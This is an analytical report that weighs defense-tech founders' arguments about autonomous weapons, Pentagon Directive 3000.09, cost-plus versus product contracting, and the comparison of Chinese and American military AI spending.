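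In Sourcery's *Trae Stephens on Anduril's Origins, Palantir DNA, Just War Theory*, Stephens argues that weapons grew steadily deadlier until the atomic bomb, and that militaries have since turned toward precision. In his view, autonomy is a further moral improvement because it makes weapons more accurate and takes soldiers out of "dull, dirty, dangerous jobs". He adds that precise conventional weapons can deter an enemy from fighting.

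The argument covers only part of just war theory. Precision helps with discrimination and proportionality, but it has no bearing on whether a war is just, since an aggressor can use an accurate missile as easily as a defender can. Stephens mentions just cause, but he explains it as having good information and knowing that an action will solve the problem. Those are sensible questions about a particular strike, but just cause is about the reason for the war.

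His best example also involves little autonomy. In Intelligencer's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023), he cites the 2022 killing of the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri in Kabul. The missile carried no explosive and, he says, injured nobody else. People had identified Zawahiri and decided to strike, so the case shows what a precise missile can do under human direction.

In a paper for the US Army War College, Bell (2025) applies just war theory to autonomous weapons and is far less reassured. His precedents are unrestricted submarine warfare, anti-personnel mines and "signature" drone strikes, which target people for their behavior without knowing who they are. In all three he finds weaker human control, trouble with discrimination and proportionality, and difficulty holding anyone accountable. Signature strikes are the most awkward case for Stephens, because accurate missiles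 could still kill the wrong people if the target was chosen incorrectly.

The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative institute, likewise describes just war theory as "a restraint on power" and warns against treating it as a blank check. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told a Carnegie Council podcast that defense companies' talk of values works as marketing, and that firms backed by venture capital need live conflicts to test and improve their products. Her point about marketing doesn't refute Stephens, since an argument that helps sell a product can still be sound. Luckey lends some support to her point about conflicts. He told the Hoover Institution that Anduril had people and weapons in Ukraine in the second week of the war and that it improves its products in the field. Improving them this way may well benefit troops, but it also gives the company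 a stake in access to wars.

Stephens and Luckey also differ. In 2023 Stephens said, "You want a human in the loop on these decisions," and he wanted an accountable person involved in every decision that could be lethal, which is stricter than the directive. Two years later Luckey told the TED audience that he loves killer robots. The two positions are compatible only if the person who launches a weapon counts as being in the loop for whatever it attacks afterwards. Stephens himself asked "who do you blame for the mistake?" if a machine makes one, but he left the question open.

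### Whether the directive has held up any weapons

No weapon had needed the senior review under Directive 3000.09 by 2019, so the review delayed none in the directive's first seven years. This is evidence against the claim that ethical rules have slowed American weapons. The review's effect since then is harder to establish because the Pentagon has declined to disclose its reviews.

Development has continued in the meantime. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg has reported on a secret program to turn jet skis into autonomous weapons, according to a Carnegie Endowment podcast. Anduril's Fury, an uncrewed fighter for the Air Force, first flew 556 days after the company signed its contract, by Luckey's count. The flight took place under the current directive, although a first flight tests the aircraft and not its autonomy in choosing targets.

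The founders seldom blame the directive for specific delays. When the Hoover Institution's interviewer asked why the United States wasn't already better than China, Luckey talked about wasteful spending, lost manufacturing skill and the American military's much wider range of missions, but not rules on autonomy. Stephens (2022) doesn't mention those rules either when he explains in *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* why the defense industry stopped innovating.

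A rule can still do harm even if no weapon is ever rejected under it. Officers may avoid proposing a weapon because they expect a long review, or because they wrongly believe that the Pentagon bans autonomous weapons. This is plausible, since CSIS described confusion about the 2012 version of the directive as widespread. But clearer guidance would correct this misunderstanding without changing the requirements. The claim that the directive has held back American weapons remains unproven, and secrecy makes it hard to settle.

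### Who pays when a weapon costs too much

Anduril has more evidence for its complaint about purchasing, which is mainly about cost-plus contracts. Under these contracts, the government repays a company's costs and adds a fee. Stephens writes that taxpayers pay such companies for every hour of work, long before there is a working product. When a program runs late, the government must either cancel it and lose what it has spent, or spend more. Luckey calls Anduril a "defense product company", meaning that it decides what to build, pays for the development and then sells the result.

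Suppose a company expects to spend $100 million on a new drone but spends $150 million. The figures below are invented and use a 6 percent fee.

| Arrangement | The government pays | The company's result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost plus a fee fixed at the start | $156 million | $6 million profit |
| Cost plus 6 percent of actual cost | $159 million | $9 million profit |
| Finished product at an agreed price of $106 million | $106 million | $44 million loss |

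Luckey compares defense contracts to a home renovation in which the builder earns more as the bill grows. Federal law forbids that arrangement, which is the one in the second row. Under the legal fixed fee, an overrun does not automatically raise the contractor's profit. But a weaker version of his complaint holds, because the government bears the whole $50 million overrun, and a contractor that learns to build the drone for half the cost can expect a smaller fee on its next contract.

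The product model also has a drawback. If the drone cost only $50 million to build, the government would pay $56 million under the fixed fee but still $106 million for the finished product. The company would keep the savings unless a competitor forced it to lower the price. Luckey says Anduril makes a margin of about 40 percent on its most mature products while charging a tenth of what competitors do. If so, the government still gets a bargain, but the bargain depends on having other sellers.

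Luckey accepts that his model has limits. No company could build a $14 billion aircraft carrier and hope that the Navy wanted it, and nobody should want private firms developing nuclear or biological weapons on speculation. Even Fury only partly fits the model. Luckey says Anduril put $900 million of its own money into the aircraft and its factory, but the company signed a government contract well before the first flight. Fortune (2026) reports that Anduril's spending on the Ohio plant alone was $900 million, so it is unclear how much went into the design.

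A fixed price does not guarantee on-time delivery either. In Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*, Stephens cites the new Air Force One as an example of Boeing's poor record. Boeing is building the planes under a fixed-price contract and has lost more than $2 billion on them. The contract protected taxpayers from much of the overrun, but the planes are years late.

### Anduril's contracts and test record

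Stephens also argues that the system keeps newcomers out. His 2022 essay says that the ten largest companies take more than 80 percent of the industry's revenue and that nearly two-thirds of major weapons contracts have a single bidder. SpaceX and Palantir had to sue for a fair chance at large contracts. In the Intelligencer interview, he said the Pentagon had "tacitly agreed" with the big contractors not to let new companies in.

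Anduril's record makes a tacit agreement hard to believe now. It beat Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to the Fury contract. It took over the Army's program for soldiers' headsets from Microsoft, whose version, Stephens says, "wasn't working". He expects Anduril to make 7,000 Barracuda cruise missiles in 2027 as part of a Pentagon purchase. In 2026 the Army also signed an agreement that lets it order up to $20 billion from the company. The Army has not promised to spend that much, but it does not set such a ceiling for a company it means to exclude. Anduril's revenue more than doubled in 2025, to $2.2 billion, and investors valued it at $61 billion in May 2026.

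Other startups may not be able to repeat Anduril's success. Luckey says he could start the company only once he had money from Oculus, and it raised another $5 billion in May 2026. A startup without rich founders can't spend hundreds of millions of dollars before its first large sale. The product model removes one barrier for new companies but requires them to raise a lot of private capital. An Army agreement of this size could also make it harder for newcomers to compete with Anduril.

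The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software had failed during a Navy exercise off California that May, and that a test of the company's counter-drone system in Oregon had started a 22-acre fire. Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development. In January 2026, Luckey acknowledged to Fortune that a portable system to protect soldiers from drones was behind schedule because the technology is complex.

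The company's reply is reasonable for tests, since a developer that never fails in testing is probably not testing hard enough, but it is less persuasive about combat. The Journal also reported that Ukrainian soldiers stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because the drones crashed and missed their targets. In 2023, Stephens had presented Altius as a more precise alternative to the artillery that was killing Ukrainian civilians.

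## Alexandr Wang and Shield AI on budgets, data and China

Alexandr Wang and the Tseng brothers of Shield AI have few objections to the Pentagon's ethical rules. In 2023 Wang asked Congress for more testing of military AI, and Brandon Tseng told senators that Shield AI builds its products to comply with Directive 3000.09. They complain mainly that the Pentagon spends too little on AI, or spends the money badly, while China advances quickly. Their case therefore depends more on facts about China than Luckey's does.

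### What Wang asked Congress for

Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, testified to a House subcommittee on July 18, 2023. He asked for more spending on AI, a central store of military data, systematic testing, new projects modeled on Project Maven, and AI training for Pentagon staff (House Armed Services Committee, *Man and Machine*, 2024).

The Pentagon produces more than 22 terabytes of data a day, Wang said, and wastes most of it. Units overwrite the hard drives or leave them in closets. He wanted every military service to send its data to one repository and label it so that engineers could train AI on it. A day's data would fit on one large hard drive, so storage can't be the main obstacle. It is harder to persuade separate offices to share data and to pay people to label it, a service that Wang's company, Scale, sells.

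Wang believed the United States could build an "insurmountable" lead this way, because its forces generate far more data than the PLA does. Outsiders have no good way to measure how much the PLA generates. Wang himself called the contest over data ready for military use a "jump ball".

He also complained that no new "pathfinder" project had begun since Maven, though that depends on what counts as one. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had run a contest in which an AI pilot beat human opposition in simulated dogfights, and a later program put an AI pilot in a real F-16 by 2022, as Ryan Tseng recounted in CSIS's *Shield AI’s Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025). Those were research demonstrations, whereas Maven went into operational use.

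Wang spoke about ethics very differently from Luckey. He called the Pentagon's AI principles "great" and said the remaining work was to make sure people followed them. Partly for that reason, he wanted testing to become a standard part of purchasing. When a member asked what kept him up at night, his answer included the military deploying AI systems without proper guardrails. Hegseth's 2026 strategy, by contrast, lists testing among the "blockers" to remove.

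Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, told the same hearing that long evaluations are one cause of delay in purchases and that standard procedures would shorten those evaluations. She drew on business experience and said the military was not her field.

Scale had a stake in testing as well as data, because it was building a platform to evaluate language models for that year's DEF CON hacker conference. The recommendation may still be right, since the Ukrainian soldiers who stopped using Anduril's Altius drones would probably have welcomed harder tests beforehand.

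Slow contracting bothered Wang less than it bothers Stephens. He praised the Pentagon's "immense strides" in fast purchasing and urged it to expand its AI office's Tradewinds program and the Defense Innovation Unit, which connects startups with the military.

### The spending claim

Wang told the subcommittee that China was on track to spend about three times as much on AI in 2023 as the US government. Representative Rich McCormick asked how the countries compared once private investment was included. Wang agreed that American companies were investing an "incredible" amount but said the disparity was in military AI, where China was investing "3X more". He added that the PLA spent 1 to 2 percent of its budget on AI, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 percent for the Pentagon.

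The figures in his written statement give smaller ratios. He put the PLA's AI spending at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion out of a $178 billion budget, and the Pentagon's at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion out of $693 billion. By those figures, the PLA spends about twice as much on AI as the Pentagon does, and about eight times as large a share of its budget. Rounding the percentages raises the eightfold difference to tenfold. Getting three times the spending requires comparing the PLA's highest figure with the Pentagon's lowest.

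The "three times" claim probably comes from two other figures in the statement, $14.75 billion for China and $5.5 billion for the United States. The Chinese figure covers the country's whole AI market, while the American one is a federal budget request, so the comparison includes Chinese companies but not American ones.

Wang's military figures come from a 2021 report by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), but CSET reached a different conclusion, describing the PLA's investment as "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military".

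For *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET researchers examined 18,354 public equipment contracts from April to November 2020 and judged 343 of them, or 1.9 percent, to be related to AI or autonomy. They estimated that the PLA spent $86 billion a year on equipment, and 1.9 percent of that is about $1.6 billion.

CSET treats this estimate as a minimum because it leaves out secret programs and much research. But the method assumes that AI's share of the money matches its share of the contracts. The AI contracts with a stated price averaged about $240,000. If other equipment contracts were typically larger, $1.6 billion could be too high for the purchases it covers.

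The $2.7 billion comes instead from an earlier CSET study, which estimated it as a ceiling on China's defense-related AI research in 2018 and added that the true amount was "possibly much less". The PLA range therefore has an estimate of purchases at its low end and a ceiling on research at its high end.

The American range is narrower in scope than the Chinese one. It comes from analyses of the Pentagon's 2020 budget that counted AI separately from autonomy. CSET reports another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems, which Wang left out. The Chinese count includes such systems, and 121 of its 343 contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles. Adding the missing money reverses the comparison in dollars:

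| Comparison | PLA | Pentagon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spending, as Wang gives it | $1.6–2.7 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion | The PLA spends about 2 times as much |
| Share of the budgets Wang uses | 0.9–1.5% | 0.12–0.19% | The PLA's share is about 8 times as large |
| AI and autonomy for both | $1.6–2.7 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion | The Pentagon spends about 1.7 times as much |
| AI and autonomy as a share | 0.9–1.5% | 0.36–0.69% | The PLA's share is just over 2 times as large |

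Even the last row may slightly favor Wang's case, because CSET derived its $1.6 billion from a PLA budget of $209 billion, not $178 billion. On the other hand, a dollar's worth of yuan buys more in China than a dollar does in the United States, and outsiders don't know the size of China's secret programs. Fedasiuk (2021), the CSET report's lead author, wrote in *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept* that both countries invest "about the same amount", in the low billions of dollars a year. Wang's claim holds only in the sense that the PLA probably gave AI a larger share of a much smaller budget.

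Members of Congress repeated the ratios at the hearing. Ro Khanna said that, as a percentage of its military budget, China spent almost ten times as much as the United States. Elissa Slotkin later said that China was investing at least three times, and sometimes ten times, as much as the United States, which changed the comparison from budget shares to dollars.

More recent counts don't support the claim either. The Pentagon committed $557 million to AI contracts in the year to August 2023, up from $190 million the year before, according to a Brookings Institution count reported by TIME. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found public PLA contracts for AI worth $535.5 million across 2023 and 2024. That figure is far from complete, because a quarter of the notices gave no price and the study had no access to classified purchases. The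 value of awards rose 12.5 percent between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024.

American plans have grown much faster. The Pentagon requested about $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group for 2027, according to a speaker quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. That is some 20 times CSET's upper figure for the PLA. The money is only a request, it would cover drones as well as software, and Chinese spending has surely risen since 2020. But a complaint from 2023 that Washington isn't trying to spend money on military AI is out of date.

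### Shield AI on rules and purchasing

Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, put Shield AI's case to a Senate forum in December 2023. The company's main product is an "AI pilot", software that flies an aircraft without a human pilot. In *Brandon Tseng’s statement for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum* (2023), he presented Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, as a safeguard that would help AI pilots deter enemies. He wrote of complying with it that "we do not see any other option".

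He did ask Congress for "appropriate regulatory waivers" for national security, citing President Biden's executive order on AI, which exempted some military uses. He wanted lawmakers to distinguish consumer products from military ones, but did not ask them to loosen the Pentagon's own directive.

Tseng's main complaint was about purchasing. The Pentagon said it was spending $4 billion on AI, but he saw "almost no programs of record" built on AI and meant to deter adversaries, and he questioned where the money was going. He wrote that most programs paid for hardware and bought software as an afterthought or not at all. He wanted them to budget for autonomy from the start, as they do for an engine. Because the Pentagon plans its budgets years ahead, an aircraft program that begins without money for autonomy may have no money to buy good software when it becomes available.

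The Brookings count gives some reason to ask his question. If the Pentagon committed $557 million to AI contracts in a year, much of the $4 billion may have gone to research, in-house work or AI inside larger programs. Such spending can be useful without giving a software supplier a lasting place in the budget. Shield AI sells this kind of software and would gain from the change.

### Who decides to kill

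Tseng's stated position on lethal force is stricter than the directive. "That is a human decision and it will always be a human decision," he told MacColl (2024) in *Shield AI’s Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine, and the AI Weapon*. He said the US military took the same view and called the idea that this might change "a crazy hypothetical". But the directive already allows weapons that choose their own targets if they pass review, and in 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic partly over a limit on lethal autonomous warfare.

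His plans for drones are also hard to reconcile with the rule. He told MacColl that one person could command a million of them. At one second per drone, that person would need more than 11 days to approve a strike by each, and so would have to approve attacks in bulk.

Jamming creates a second difficulty. In *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft*, Tseng (2026) warned Taiwan against buying systems that need an operator on a live video or control link, because China will cut the link. An operator can't approve a strike by a drone that has lost contact, so a person must decide before launch. Tseng's rule holds if that person has chosen the particular ships or vehicles to attack. But if the person has chosen only an area and a type of target, the software picks the individual targets, and the directive would class the weapon as autonomous.

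Tseng did not say in either interview which of these he would accept. His Senate statement suggests he may accept the second, at least against warships. In it, he called a 1980s Tomahawk missile that searched for Soviet vessels on its own arguably the first fully autonomous weapon in service, and cited it as an example of a technology that people had learned to trust.

### What has changed for Shield AI

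In 2015, Shield AI co-founder Brandon Tseng expected autonomous systems to be everywhere in defense by 2035. He now expects this between 2040 and 2045, and says he underestimated how long purchasing and investors would take to catch up. He thinks the Pentagon still treats software as something that should be "nearly free".

He sees the first signs of improvement in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which includes Anduril's Fury, and the Low-Cost Unmanned Combat Attack System. He says they are the first real attempts to fund autonomy together with large numbers of aircraft. Shield AI's software has flown on Fury, so the company has benefited from the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program.

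Engineering has sped up much more than budgeting. Shield AI needed three years to get its AI pilot flying on an F-16 but only 120 days for a Kratos Firejet, a jet-powered drone. Tseng says two engineers can now do the same for a one-way attack drone in under two weeks, which would mean the software can be ready long before the next budget.

Tseng also concedes, as founders seldom do, that company valuations have outpaced programs of record across the industry and that the Pentagon shouldn't feel obliged to keep every startup alive. A company without a program of record may have a product the military doesn't need.

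Raising private money used to be the harder problem for Shield AI. Ryan Tseng told CSIS that the company's first offer, for $5 million, required it to abandon its national security mission. The founders refused and waited another year for $800,000. He linked investors' reluctance to Google and Maven, but the Google protest came later, in 2018. Some investors may have had moral objections, while others probably thought defense was a poor investment. Ryan Tseng himself thought the company was a "dumb business" when his brother first proposed it. By June 2025 Shield AI had raised more than $1 billion.

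Shield AI also faced a technical problem in Ukraine that neither brother can blame on the Pentagon. The aircraft it sent early in the war failed because Russian jamming cut off their GPS and communications, and faster purchasing would not have fixed that. In 2024 it returned with a V-BAT drone set to switch to another navigation method at 200 feet, where the company expected it to lose GPS. The drone lost the signal at about two feet and flew 60 kilometers the wrong way. Engineers changed the software within 24 hours, and the drone later located a Russian air defense system that Ukrainian forces destroyed.

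### Whether China has scruples

In his Senate statement, Tseng wrote that America's enemies have "no compunctions on putting guardrails up around their AI". He evidently meant that they build without guardrails, though the literal meaning is the opposite. Wang, however, had told the House that summer that he expected China to hold back on large language models because they are hard to censor, and noted that new Chinese regulations required AI to respect socialist values. Those guardrails protect the Communist Party rather than civilians in wartime, but they can still slow the development of a technology.

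The best evidence on military scruples is Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). He read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defense industry wrote 16. Many of the experts feared that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or attack friendly forces. They also worried that the PLA trailed the United States, lacked good military data and had weak standards for testing.

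These articles show that at least some people in China's defense establishment have qualms. They can't show how common the qualms are, because Bresnick chose the 59 for discussing problems. He makes no claim about the writers' influence, and he notes that many would not know about secret work and that censorship may have removed some opinions. Part of the concern is practical, since soldiers won't use a system they distrust.

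CSET found in 2021 that laboratories affiliated with the Chinese military were pursuing target recognition and fire control that lethal autonomous weapons could use, even though some PLA officers had serious doubts about such weapons. Tseng's claims about surveillance and propaganda are better supported. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes PLA requests for gait recognition, tools to recover deleted data, and technology for making as well as detecting deepfakes.

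### How the PLA buys AI

Probasco and colleagues drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and studied those for command, intelligence and targeting in detail. Their findings support the founders' complaint about purchasing. Most requests had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is prototyping and experimenting quickly. The requests were also unusually explicit, probably to attract companies that had never worked with the military. They recommend both purchasing reform in the United States and "responsible AI adoption".

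However, a request for a system does not show that a working one exists. The researchers saw no classified documents, found no requests for major weapons, and left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies. It is also unfair to compare three to six months for a small Chinese experiment with the years an American fighter program takes. The Pentagon's best case of 45 days, which Stanley reported to Congress, covers only the award of a contract.

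Contract awards show more clearly who gets the work. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years and examined the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. They won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions did. When they bid, they won about as often as state companies, although the notices list only the three most competitive bidders.

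Stephens and the Tsengs want the Pentagon to be this open to newcomers. But state-owned companies took about 63 percent of the stated contract value among these suppliers, and their average contract was more than four times as large as a private company's. It is also uncertain which companies are truly private, because McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies disclosed. The top private winner, iFlytek Digital, had passed from its parent company to a group that included the parent's executives.

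Brandon Tseng's main worry about China is now whether it could build weapons in the numbers a war would require, which is hard to judge from small AI contracts. He said in a 2026 interview that China has two to three times the industrial capacity of the United States and installed nearly ten times as many industrial robots in 2024. He proposes combining American production with that of allies and partners such as Japan, South Korea and Australia.
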